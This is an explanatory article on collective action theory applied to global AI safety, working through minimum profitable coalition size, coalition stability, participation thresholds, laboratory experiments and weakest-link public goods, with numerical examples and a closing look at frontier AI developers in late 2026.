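# Minimum Profitable Coalitions for Global AI Safety

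## What is a minimum profitable coalition?

A minimum profitable coalition is the smallest group whose members all gain by supplying a public good together, even if everyone outside the group benefits without contributing. The idea is part of collective action theory, a branch of economics and political science about why people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Writers on the subject use k for the number of members such a group needs.

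For artificial intelligence, the good is a lower chance of catastrophe, such as people losing control of a very capable system or using one to build a weapon that kills on a global scale. Providing it requires restraint, which means slowing or limiting one's own AI development or making it safer. If k equals the number of states and companies that could build dangerous systems, a single refusal defeats the effort. If k is two or three, a few of them could begin without waiting for the rest, and would come out ahead even if the rest showed no restraint.

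### Public goods and free-riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) called a good public for a group if anyone who supplies it to one member cannot feasibly withhold it from the others. A good still counts as public if excluding people is possible but too expensive to be worthwhile. The same good can be public for one group and private for another. A parade, for example, is a public good for people whose windows overlook the route, but a private one for people who must buy a seat in the stands.

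Many public goods are also what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. For example, many ships can steer by the same lighthouse without dimming it. A good can be public in Olson's sense without being non-rival. If nobody can keep the neighbours from eating a pie, the pie is public, but each slice taken leaves less for the others.

Protection from an AI catastrophe fits the definition closely. Suppose one company spends years making its systems safe and a rival does not. If the rival's system causes a global disaster, the careful company and its home country suffer along with everyone else. A developer that lowers the chance of disaster by holding back also lowers it for its rivals and for countries that have never trained a model, and it cannot charge them. The protection is also non-rival, because one country's safety does not use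 up another's.

The public-good argument for AI safety applies only to risks that people cannot avoid by choosing a better product. A company that stops its chatbot from giving bad medical advice keeps much of the benefit through customer loyalty, so the effort is worthwhile without a coalition.

Free-riding means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. The political theorist Russell Hardin gives the example of car engines in *The Free Rider Problem*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If every driver pays a little extra for a cleaner engine, everyone breathes better air. But one driver's contribution is too small for anyone, even that driver, to notice, so each has a reason to keep the money and let others pay. If all drivers reason this way, the air stays dirty. Hardin found the same idea in David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours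 can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he drops out, but a thousand cannot because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to others.

### Olson's three kinds of group

Olson asked when a single member of a group would find it worthwhile to pay for a good that benefits everybody. The member gains by paying the entire cost, C, if F × V is greater than C, where V is the good's value to the whole group and F is the member's share of that value. His example was property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. In a version with invented figures, the rebate is worth $100,000 to all the owners in a district combined, and the campaign costs $30,000. An owner with half the taxable property would save $50,000 and would fund the campaign alone, but an owner with a tenth of it would save only $10,000 and would not.

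Olson called a group privileged if at least one member, like the large landowner, would gain from supplying the good even if it had to bear the full cost alone. He expected such a group to get the good, though he allowed that a member willing to pay might hold out for a while in the hope that another would pay first. The group would still get less of the good than would be best for it as a whole, because the landowner stops spending once another dollar of lobbying saves the landowner less than a dollar, regardless of how much it would save the neighbours.

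In an intermediate group, no member gains enough to provide the collective good alone, but there are few enough members to notice who is contributing. The group may or may not obtain the good, and doing so requires at least a tacit agreement. A latent group has so many members that nobody notices whether any one of them contributes. Olson thought that only a separate reward or penalty aimed at individuals, such as a fine for not contributing, would get them to contribute.

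A group is privileged only if its k is 1, meaning that at least one state would gain by exercising restraint alone. Two great powers that would each lose by exercising restraint alone, but would each gain by doing so together, are an intermediate group with a k of 2, even if they are rich and well armed. The difference matters in practice because a state that profits from acting alone needs nobody's consent, whereas each member of a pair has to believe that the other will do its part.

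### Schelling's smallest viable coalition

Olson's categories leave a wide range between one member and many. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, defined a specific number of members within that range.

Schelling began with Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins, whose skull was broken by a hockey stick in 1969. *Newsweek* reported afterwards that players would not start wearing helmets individually, some out of vanity and many because they believed a helmet would slow them down and give their opponents an edge. "It's foolish not to wear a helmet," one player told the magazine, but he didn't wear one because the others didn't, and he thought nobody would mind if the league required them. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in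 Boston knew he did not.

Schelling generalised the problem to any number of identical actors who face the same either-or choice. Each actor does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but also does better the more of the others cooperate. If k or more actors cooperate, where k is some number greater than 1, they do better than if nobody had cooperated, but any smaller number of cooperators does not.

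He drew this as two curves. The horizontal axis shows how many actors cooperate, and the height of each curve shows how much an actor gains. The curve for outsiders starts at zero, when nobody cooperates, and rises as more actors do. The curve for members also rises but is always lower, because members carry a burden that outsiders avoid. It starts below zero because an actor who cooperates alone loses, and it crosses zero at k. Beyond k, members gain from cooperating, though outsiders still gain more.

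Schelling called a coalition that reaches this size "viable". The term concerns the members' own gains and losses, not the merit of their project. He pointed out that people who organise themselves in this way may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence.

He did not work out k for hockey. If players without helmets have an edge, a few helmeted players could lose more from the disadvantage than they gain in safety, and k might be close to the whole league. That would explain why players wanted a rule and showed no interest in a voluntary group. The helmet is also a flawed model for AI because it protects only the player wearing it.

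Schelling's whaling vessels are a closer example. Captains who limit their catch leave more whales for every vessel, including those that observe no limit. But if enough vessels hunt without limit, no number of restrained captains can make restraint worthwhile, so the outcome depends on how many stay outside the coalition. With a lighthouse, once enough shipowners share the cost to make it worthwhile for them, any number of free riders can use the light without adding to the cost, so k stays the same however many ships pass. A harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once shows how sharply k can change. If there are 100 owners with one vessel each, 90 can solve the problem by sailing only a third of the time, because that leaves 30 of their vessels in the harbour at once, plus the other 10. If there are 120 owners, all 120 must take part.

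New AI developers may or may not raise k, the minimum size of a profitable coalition. If each developer adds a separate danger, a newcomer raises the total risk but does not change the value of the members' restraint, so k stays the same. If newcomers take up whatever work the members give up, k rises with each arrival and may become too large to reach. Countries that benefit from restraint but develop no AI do not affect k in either case. *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (Hovi, 1986) makes the general point, crediting an earlier article by Chamberlin, that Olson's claim that a larger group dilutes each member's share holds for goods that people use up but has no meaning for goods that all can enjoy in full.

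### The use of k in international relations

Hardin made k central to his book *Collective Action* (1982). He argued that Olson had merged two classifications that do not always match, one by incentives (privileged or latent) and one by group size (small or large). A very large group may contain a few members who would benefit from providing the good together without help from the rest, and they can be identified using k but not a head count. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hardin described this "k-subgroup" as a set, perhaps much smaller than the whole, that would benefit even if only its own members contributed. He argued that the subgroup faces its own collective-action problem, made worse by the feeling that the others are getting away with something. He also argued that its members cannot punish the free riders by ceasing to contribute, because they would harm themselves.

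Scholars of international relations had meanwhile developed hegemonic stability theory, which covers the special case in which k is 1. It attributed the open world economy of the late nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries to one dominant state, first Britain and then the United States. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger used Olson's theory to argue that a stable world economy is a public good, and that states will supply too little of it unless one of them is large enough to gain by supplying it more or less alone. This seemed to imply that cooperation would decay as the dominant state declined.

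Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, replied that this follows only if the remaining states cannot act together, an assumption he thought unlikely to hold. Using simple formal models, he showed that a dominant state's decline may even leave states better off as a whole, with the benefits more fairly distributed. The decline can raise k from 1 to 2 or 3, in which case cooperation can survive but now requires negotiation. Such models show that this is possible, but they cannot show how often it has happened. The possibility matters for AI because a coalition may profit from restraint even if no single country would profit from restraint alone.

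### How to calculate k

The simplest calculation assumes that all actors are alike. Suppose an actor that exercises restraint loses c and gives every actor, itself included, a benefit b. In a coalition of s members, each member receives b × s and loses c, so it does at least as well as it would with no coalition if b × s is at least c. The minimum size of a profitable coalition, k, is therefore c/b rounded up to a whole number.

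McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) derived this result in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, using a model with two conditions. The cost c must be greater than b, since otherwise each actor would exercise restraint on its own. With n actors, n × b must also be greater than c, or restraint by everyone would not be worth the cost. The calculations below use their definition of a profitable coalition as one whose members at least break even.

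Suppose there are ten actors, with b = 1 and c = 3.5. In a coalition of three, each member would receive 3 and give up 3.5, a net loss of 0.5. A fourth member raises the benefit to 4, so each member has a net gain of 0.5. So k is 4, the next whole number above c/b = 3.5. The six outsiders each receive 4 and give up nothing.

A minimum-size coalition can fall far short of the best result. If all ten actors exercised restraint, each would net 6.5, for a total of 65. With four members, each member nets 0.5 and each of the six outsiders gets 4, for a total of 26.

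States and companies are not alike, of course. Schelling suggested a small repair, which was to count an actor with twice the influence and twice the stake as a coalition of two. Where the differences are less tidy, as Hovi observed, it may no longer be enough to know how many actors cooperate; one must also know which. The test then has to run member by member. An actor profits from belonging to a coalition if

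(the fall in the probability of catastrophe that it expects from the coalition) × (its loss from a catastrophe) ≥ (its cost of restraint).

The coalition is profitable if every member passes. Olson's condition for a privileged group is the same test applied to a coalition of one.

The fall in probability is the difference between the probability when everyone races and the probability when the members hold back while outsiders keep racing. Each member uses its own estimate of that fall, so two governments with different views of the danger can reach opposite answers about the same proposal. The cost of restraint includes the safety work, the forgone sales, and whatever the member would have won by reaching advanced AI first. The multiplication assumes that an actor values a four-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing 100 at exactly 4, though a cautious government might value it more.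 The test counts each member's own gains and costs without transfers, which are payments from members that gain more to members that gain less. Such payments could make a coalition profitable for every member when one member's gain would otherwise fall slightly short of its cost.

### An example with five unequal actors

The following numbers are invented to show how the test works. Five actors, A to E, develop advanced AI. A causes 50% of the total risk, B 30%, C 10%, D 6% and E 4%. If all five race, the chance of a catastrophe is 5%. Each actor would lose 100 in a catastrophe and 3.5 by exercising restraint. An actor that exercises restraint removes its own share of the risk, and the others neither speed up nor slow down in response.

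If A holds back alone, the chance of catastrophe falls from 5% to 2.5%. A gains 2.5% of 100, or 2.5, but gives up 3.5, so it will not act alone. If B also holds back, the chance falls by 80%, from 5% to 1%. Each then gains 4.0 and gives up 3.5.

| Members | Share of risk removed | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Benefit to every actor | Net result for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
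| A and C | 60% | 2.0% | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| B, C, D and E | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| A, C, D and E | 70% | 1.5% | 3.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 80% | 1.0% | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| All five | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | +1.5 |

Here k is 2, and A and B are the only pair that qualifies. A coalition at least breaks even on restraint if it accounts for 70% or more of the risk, since 70% of 5 is 3.5. No coalition can reach that level without A, because the other four together account for only 50%. If B refused, A could still break even by recruiting C, D and E, but it would need three partners instead of one, and none of the four would gain anything.

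The group of five is not privileged in Olson's sense, even though A alone causes half the danger. It would be privileged if A's cost of restraint fell to 2.5 or less, because A would then at least break even by restraining itself alone.

C, D and E each gain 4.0 from the restraint of A and B at no cost to themselves, so each finishes 3.5 ahead of either A or B. If they joined too, the five actors' combined net benefit would fall from 13 to 7.5. C's restraint would cost 3.5 and bring 0.5 to each of the five actors, or 2.5 in all, and the sums for D and E are worse. Schelling had noted that the collective total can peak with some actors outside the coalition. That happens here because restraint costs a small contributor to the risk as much as a large one, and a lower cost for C, D and E would change the answer. A and B reduce the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 1%, and the remaining 1% comes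 entirely from C, D and E, who are still racing.

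## Will a profitable coalition form and hold?

In the five-actor example, A and B each gain 0.5 if both hold back. But if A held back and B kept racing, B would gain 2.5. A coalition is profitable if its members do better than they would with no coalition, but a member deciding whether to stay compares membership with leaving while the others still hold back. In many profitable coalitions, at least one member would do better by leaving.

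### Internal and external stability

A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first used this test on price-fixing cartels, where a firm that quits can sell more at the high price its former partners maintain. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) applies the test to pollution treaties and finds that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) addresses the same problem. An agreement between states has to be self-enforcing because no third party can compel them to keep it.

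In the previous section's example of ten actors, each member loses 3.5 by restraining itself and gives every actor, including itself, a benefit of 1. In a coalition of five, each member gains 1.5 overall. If one leaves and the other four continue, it gains 4 instead, because it avoids losing 3.5 and gives up only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint. The other four will continue because each still gains 0.5. A coalition of five therefore loses a member, and so does any larger one.

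With four members, however, nobody gains by leaving. If one left, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero. Nobody gains by joining either, since becoming the fifth member would cut an outsider's payoff from 4 to 1.5. McEvoy's *Not It* proves that when actors are identical and each contribution adds the same amount, the smallest profitable coalition is the only one that is both internally and externally stable. A and B form a stable pair by the same reasoning, because if one stopped holding back, the other would too.

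Hardin's point that members cannot punish free riders without harming themselves is right for a coalition larger than k. At exactly k, if one member defects, the others are better off no longer holding back, so their threat to stop is believable. If three of the four would hold back whatever happened, there would be no such threat, and the fourth could leave and collect 3 instead of 0.5. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that promises to go slowly regardless of its rivals may make it easier for them to speed up.

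Whether a coalition holds depends heavily on what a member expects the others to do if it leaves. Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, point out that if any exit caused the whole coalition to collapse, every profitable coalition would be stable, including one of all ten actors. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts two schools, one expecting only small stable coalitions and the other a grand coalition of everybody. The optimistic school has to explain why nine actors, each gaining 5.5 from their own restraint, would give up that gain because a tenth had left. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects to models that rely on such punishments, which the punishers would have no incentive to carry out.

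### Why the stable coalition achieves so little

The stable coalition of four produces a total gain of only 26, compared with 65 if all ten actors cooperated. This shortfall is largest when full cooperation would bring the largest gain. The table varies only the cost of restraint, keeping the ten actors and the benefit of 1.

| Cost of restraint | Size of stable coalition | Combined gain, stable coalition | Combined gain, all ten | Share achieved |
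|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 | 40% |
| 8.5 | 9 | 13.5 | 15 | 90% |

When restraint requires little sacrifice, two actors can benefit from practicing it together, and nobody else then has a reason to join. When it requires a large sacrifice, nearly everyone must take part to make it worthwhile, but they gain little. McEvoy and Stranlund trace this result to Barrett's 1994 article and call it pessimistic for anyone pursuing a cooperative goal. Barrett concluded that when many countries share the resource, self-enforcing agreements can do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

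If k is small, a first AI agreement is easier to reach, but the result also predicts that the agreement will stay small and that the danger from outsiders will remain.

These models treat joining as a single decision, but states and companies deal with one another for years and can retaliate against a defection. In the standard theory of repeated games, patient players who expect to keep meeting can sustain full cooperation through the threat of retaliation. Barrett doubts that this applies to treaties, because the parties can renegotiate. Punishing a defector also hurts the punishers, so they are tempted to strike a new bargain instead. Full cooperation can survive this temptation between two players but may not among three or more, which gives a coalition of two an advantage over a coalition of three that cost-benefit calculations do not capture. Barrett adds that cooperation is often hardest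 when the gains are largest, because deterring free-riding then takes severe penalties, which are often not credible.

### Everyone prefers to be an outsider

Ten actors can form 210 different groups of four, and each of these groups would be stable, so we can know that four actors will hold back without knowing which four. Every actor would like one of these groups to form but would prefer not to be in it.

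Carraro and Siniscalco compare the situation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. In a prisoners' dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but in chicken, a player who is sure the other won't swerve does better to swerve, because crashing is worse. An actor that can convince the others it will never join may therefore push them into forming the coalition without it.

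Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, showed that this can happen even if every party has all the relevant information and can sign binding contracts. In their example, identical regions clean up shared pollution, and the cost to each rises with the square of its effort. Regions propose coalitions in turn, and a coalition's membership is fixed once it forms. With two regions, both join, because each gets 2 instead of the 1.5 it would get if they acted separately. With four, full cooperation would give each region 8. But if one region commits to staying out, the other three still gain by working together, and it gets 9.5 while they get 5.5 each. The first region to move can foresee this, so it stays out.

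With five regions, full cooperation returns. A region that stayed out would expect the remaining four to split in the same way, one alone and three together, which would leave it with 10.5 instead of the 12.5 it gets by joining. Full cooperation next appears with eight regions and then with thirteen. The exact numbers depend on the cost function, but generally an actor has most reason to stay out when it is confident that the rest will go ahead without it. A government that rules out any AI slowdown before talks begin may doubt the danger, or it may be trying to move first.

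If several actors try this at once, no coalition forms. Others may hold out, delaying in the hope that enough actors will join first. McEvoy distinguishes this from opting out early, which puts the burden on those still undecided. Delay does little harm in a negotiation about a slow-moving problem, but in an AI race the danger grows while everybody waits.

### Participation thresholds

A participation threshold is a rule that an agreement takes effect only after enough parties have joined. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice note in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* that most international environmental agreements contain one. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had two. A minimum number of countries had to ratify it, and those countries had to account for at least 55% of 1990 emissions.

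A threshold removes the fear of restraining alone. In the ten-actor example, the first actor to restrain itself loses 2.5 and keeps losing if nobody follows. If the agreement takes effect only at the fourth signature, an actor loses nothing by signing early and gains 0.5 once four have signed. After six actors have refused, each of the remaining four knows that the agreement will fail if it refuses too. McEvoy and Stranlund call such an actor critical, and a critical actor that cares only about its own payoff will always join.

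When actors are unequal, the threshold can be set as a share of the total risk of catastrophe rather than a number of signatories. In the five-actor example, any coalition responsible for 70% of the risk at least breaks even, so a 70% threshold would protect every signatory from a loss. Kyoto's emissions rule worked this way, though a country's emissions are far easier to measure than a developer's share of the risk.

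Outsiders still do better than members under a threshold of four. Raising the threshold to ten solves this only if the signatories would really let the agreement fail when one actor refuses. Each actor would then have to choose between gaining 6.5 and gaining nothing. But if nine have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine could each gain 5.5 by dropping the rule and going ahead, and the tenth knows it. A threshold of ten also gives a veto to whichever actor takes the danger least seriously.

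Carraro and colleagues asked why countries tempted to free-ride would bind themselves to a minimum-participation rule. In their model, countries choose both the threshold and whether to join, and some of them form a coalition held together by a binding threshold. Self-interested countries can therefore adopt a modest threshold, but it does not by itself bring every country into the coalition.

Barrett argues that getting countries to comply with a treaty is easier than getting them to join, because a country that cheats would at most act as if it had never joined. A penalty large enough to stop a country from leaving is therefore large enough to stop it from cheating. This assumes that the other members can detect cheating. A state has to give notice to withdraw from a treaty, but a developer could secretly train a forbidden model while its partners continued to hold back.

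### How often do minimum coalitions form in the laboratory?

If people cared only about their own earnings, a coalition would form every time the threshold was set at the smallest profitable size. McEvoy tested this with students in groups of ten. Each player had up to a minute to join or opt out, and a screen showed how many others had joined, refused or not yet decided. If too few joined, everyone earned 8 experimental dollars, worth 80 US cents. The players made 13 such decisions, and the software reshuffled the groups every time.

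In one version, k was 3, and a three-member coalition gave each member 10 and each outsider 17. In the other, restraint cost about twice as much and k was 6, and a six-member coalition gave each member 11 and each outsider 26. Coalitions formed in 96% of trials when three members were enough, but in only 62% when six were needed.

The point at which players opted out also varied with k. When k was 6, at least half of the players at each of the first four turns opted out, as the theory of moving first suggests. When k was 3, most of the early players joined, and free riding tended to happen later. When k was 3, 70% of the coalitions that formed had more members than they needed, compared with 12% when k was 6.

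The higher threshold came with a wider gap between members and outsiders, so this experiment could not show which one caused the worse outcome. McEvoy and Stranlund reused its data and ran two more versions at Appalachian State University to separate the two effects. Each row below covers 52 trials.

| Members needed | Member's earnings at minimum size | Outsider's earnings | Coalitions formed |
|---|---|---|---|
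| 3 | 10 | 17 | 96.2% |
| 6 | 10 | 17 | 86.5% |
| 3 | 11 | 26 | 75.0% |
| 6 | 11 | 26 | 61.5% |

A wider gap reduced the success rate by 21 percentage points when three members were needed and by 25 when six were. The number of members needed had a smaller effect, which was mostly not statistically significant. Coalitions failed more often with the wide gap even though members of the minimum coalition earned slightly more in those versions. Players could see when their own decision was critical, so confusion probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Some players evidently preferred 8 for everybody to 11 for themselves and 26 for the people who had refused to join.

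McEvoy and Stranlund explain this with a model in which people dislike earning less than others. Each member values the coalition at its own gain minus a fraction of the other players' average lead over it. In the ten-actor example from the previous section, the six outsiders are each 3.5 ahead of a member and the three fellow members are level with it, so the average lead is 2.33. The member gains 0.5, so it would rather the coalition failed if the fraction is above roughly 0.21. At a fraction of 0.5, it would reject a coalition of four but accept one of five. Resentment of free riders can therefore produce a larger coalition or none.

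### When players could reject a coalition

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players reject a small coalition. Groups of four played 20 rounds together at the University of Amsterdam. In each round, every player received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to put all their points into a common project. The volunteers learned how many of them there were, then voted on whether to form the organisation, and a single no vote stopped it. Members shared a running cost of 2 points.

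In one version, each point put into the project returned 0.4 to every player, so k was 3. Three members would earn about 23 points each, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. A fourth player who stayed out and kept the original 20 points would earn 44. In the other version, each point returned 0.65 and k was 2.

When exactly k players volunteered, they approved the organisation 23% of the time in the first version and 38% in the second. When all four volunteered, approval rose to 69% and 91%. As a result, 83% of the organisations that formed in the first version and 68% in the second included everyone. The volunteers had predicted, on average, a more than 60% chance that all four players would volunteer.

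Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the rejections to a concern for fairness. Because the same four people met for 20 rounds, players could also have rejected a coalition of three as a tactic, hoping that the fourth would join in a later round. Kosfeld and colleagues noted this possibility in a 2006 draft. McEvoy's reshuffled groups left much less room for such tactics, and players still blocked profitable coalitions, so fairness probably explains at least part of the result. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2015), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, found a similar pattern when players voted on the threshold themselves. Cooperation was very successful when the best outcome required everyone, but players often deliberately blocked profitable coalitions that let some people free-ride.

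*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, reports an experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, again in groups of ten. The experiment dropped the threshold and let members adjust how much they contributed, with each extra unit costing more than the last. Under such costs, if one member leaves, the others cut back instead of stopping, and the stable coalition has three members. The experiment therefore tests stability in general and does not measure k in the simple linear sense.

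When the rules required members to contribute whatever was best for the coalition as a whole, an average of 3.5 players joined, close to the prediction. Contributions averaged 12.1 units per player, no better than the 12.3 in groups without a coalition and far below the ideal of 50. The coalition helped a little in the later rounds, as purely voluntary contributions declined.

Halving members' obligations did not attract more of them. In theory the coalition should have doubled to six, but only 3.2 players joined on average. Membership rose to 5.1 and average contributions rose to 14.8 when members set the terms themselves. Each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. Average contributions reached 22.1 in groups where all ten players had to take part in setting the minimum. Larger coalitions agreed on weaker terms relative to what would have been best for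 them, which fits Barrett's warning that a treaty everyone signs may require little of its members.

### From students to states

These experiments are better evidence about motives than about success rates. The students were interchangeable, knew the exact payoffs and could not break a commitment once the software had recorded it. Governments and companies differ in power, disagree about the size of the danger and may cheat. A student who blocked a coalition in McEvoy's experiment gave up at most a few dimes. A country that refused a profitable agreement on AI could lose vastly more, and Kosfeld and colleagues did find fewer rejections when the common project was more productive. But an outsider in an AI race might gain a lead over the members as well as avoiding the sacrifices of restraint, and the experiments suggest that coalitions fail when outsiders do much better than members.

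States sometimes object to free riders in similar terms. Kosfeld and colleagues cite a Dutch government advisory council, which in 2006 recommended against sticking too tightly to the Kyoto criteria, partly because large countries such as the United States had not ratified the treaty. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without it. Either remark could reflect a concern about fairness or a judgement about k, namely that too few members remained to make the country's own effort worthwhile.

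McEvoy and Stranlund recommend setting thresholds above the smallest profitable size, to allow for members who resent outsiders benefiting without joining. Such a threshold is hard to believe if the signatories are purely self-interested, because they would go ahead without the last member. The Amsterdam volunteers usually refused to go ahead without everyone, and when k was 3, 86% of the organisations formed in the last five rounds included all four players. Three volunteers who turned down an organisation gave up about 3 points each and could try again in the next round, but governments that held out for a fairer AI agreement would be racing in the meantime.

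## What kind of public good is AI safety, and how many actors must supply it?

The calculations so far have mostly added up each actor's restraint, so a fourth coalition member contributes as much as the first. Many public goods work differently. One successful deflection is enough to stop an asteroid, while a disease can return if a single country fails to eliminate it. The number of members an AI coalition needs therefore depends on how their efforts combine.

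### Summation, best shot and weakest link

Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, describe three typical rules. The result depends on total effort under summation, on the largest single effort under best shot, and on the smallest under weakest link. The classic weakest-link example comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who in 1983 imagined islanders each building a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so extra height anywhere else is wasted.

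Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* sorts international problems in a similar way. Asteroid defence depends on the single best effort, climate protection on the combined effort of all countries, and disease eradication on the weakest link. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, reproduces his table of these problems.

With a best-shot good, k is 1 if any actor values the result at more than the full cost of supplying it. With a summation good, a few large actors can be enough, as A and B are in the five-actor example. With a weakest-link good, k is the number of actors whose failure would ruin the result.

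AI safety could fall anywhere between a summation good and a weakest-link good, depending on how dangerous each developer is. Suppose there are ten developers, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe and 3.5 by holding back. Each developer that races has the same chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and a developer that holds back has no chance of causing one.

| Chance that one racing developer causes a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if all ten race | k | Chance of catastrophe if k developers hold back |
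|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 4 | 5.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 1 | 61.3% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6 | 93.8% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 9 | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 10 | 0% |

At 1%, the risks are nearly additive, so k is 4, as under simple summation. At 10%, each developer poses enough risk to gain by holding back even if no other developer does. Above that, k rises because the outsiders would probably cause a catastrophe whatever the members did. At 100%, the good is a pure weakest link, so every developer has to take part.

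A profitable coalition can also leave the world in great danger. At 50%, each of the six members is about 2.7 better off, but a catastrophe is still 94% likely.

The pattern follows from a short formula. The benefit of a coalition to each member is

(the chance that no outsider causes a catastrophe) × (the chance that at least one member would have caused one) × (the member's loss from a catastrophe).

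Restraint makes a difference only when both conditions hold.

One advantage of a pure weakest link over summation is that nobody can free-ride. A developer that left the coalition of ten would save 3.5 but lose 100. Caparrós and Finus conclude that identical actors need no agreement to coordinate their policies, but they do need confidence in one another. If one of the ten seems certain to race, the other nine would each give up 3.5 for nothing, so universal racing is also self-sustaining.

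### Paying the weakest link

Real actors differ, and the one with the least interest in the good sets the level for everyone. A coalition that wants more protection has to ask that actor to do more than it would choose for itself, which it will refuse to do without compensation. Caparrós and Finus find that cooperation between unequal actors fails for this reason unless there are transfers, but that well-designed transfers can make even a coalition of everyone stable. In their scheme, each member receives what it would have had by leaving, plus a share of whatever the coalition gains beyond that. Differences between actors can even help, because raising the lowest effort may be worth a great deal to the others.

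Suppose that developers A and B can avert a catastrophe only if both hold back, at a cost of 3.5 each. A values averting it at 10, and B values it at 2. B would lose 1.5 by joining, so it refuses and A gets nothing. If A pays B 2 on condition that B holds back, B gains 0.5 and A gains 4.5. Neither would do better by leaving, because the protection and the payment would both end.

The economist Todd Sandler had argued less formally that the best-off actors should support the weakest link with money or help in kind. For example, a leading AI company might give a careless rival its safety tools and the staff time to install them.

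But a developer that expects payment has a reason to understate its concern about catastrophe. The total payment also rises with the number of reluctant developers. A could afford to pay 2 to each of three developers like B, but paying four would cost it more than it gained.

### Which parts of AI safety follow which rule?

AI safety includes several tasks, and the efforts of different actors combine differently in each. Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers intend, is close to a best-shot good, because once one laboratory publishes a method that works, nobody else has to discover it again. AI Impacts and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) both put such technical problems in the same category as asteroid defence. The 2025 report gives the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically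 that software will behave as specified.

But a published method protects people only if developers use it. Discovery is a best-shot good, but adoption is a weakest-link good if a single careless developer could cause a disaster. Publication can also make the race more dangerous. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which the same work makes AI both safer and more powerful. For instance, a better understanding of what happens inside a model may help people both supervise it and build a stronger one. A government that fears the gain in power may keep the method secret, in which case the method protects only the people who have it.

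Slower capability growth is closer to a summation good. Developers learn from one another's results, and each powerful new system adds some danger, so every developer that slows down helps a little. Summation no longer fits if the danger begins at a particular level of capability, because the first developer to reach that level then determines when the danger begins, and slowing the others does not postpone it.

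Preventing the release of an uncontrollable system is a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to disease control, since unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone, and suggest basic safety and monitoring wherever companies develop or deploy AI. They classify shared safety standards as an aggregate effort, but they also worry that developers will move to countries with looser rules. If one such country is enough to undo the standards, then shared standards are a weakest-link problem too.

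AI Impacts had assumed that governments would lead the development of superintelligence, and it feared that one of them would keep the benefits for itself, or that fear of this would start a race. It classified protection against these political outcomes as "mutual restraint", Barrett's category for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. Blomquist and colleagues leave this category out, and AI Impacts did not apply the weakest-link category to AI.

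Whether AI safety is classed as mutual restraint or as a weakest-link good affects what a coalition should spend its effort on. According to Barrett's table, mutual restraint requires enforcement but no cost sharing, whereas weakest-link goods sometimes require both. Both labels apply to AI, because "mutual restraint" describes what the members do and "weakest link" describes how much depends on each of them. The idea that restraint needs no cost sharing fits AI badly, because a developer that holds back gives up income, and the least worried developer may want compensation.

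Blomquist and colleagues also suggest that a great power might act as a privileged group by setting and enforcing safety standards for its own reasons. That would make k equal to 1. They add that acting alone could intensify the race and so cancel some of the benefit.

### Who could cause a catastrophe in late 2026?

Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a global catastrophe, so nobody knows how many actors could build one. The closest substitute is the number of companies that can build models at or near the frontier, since they would probably reach that level first.

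Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in AI capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google's newest model close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service.

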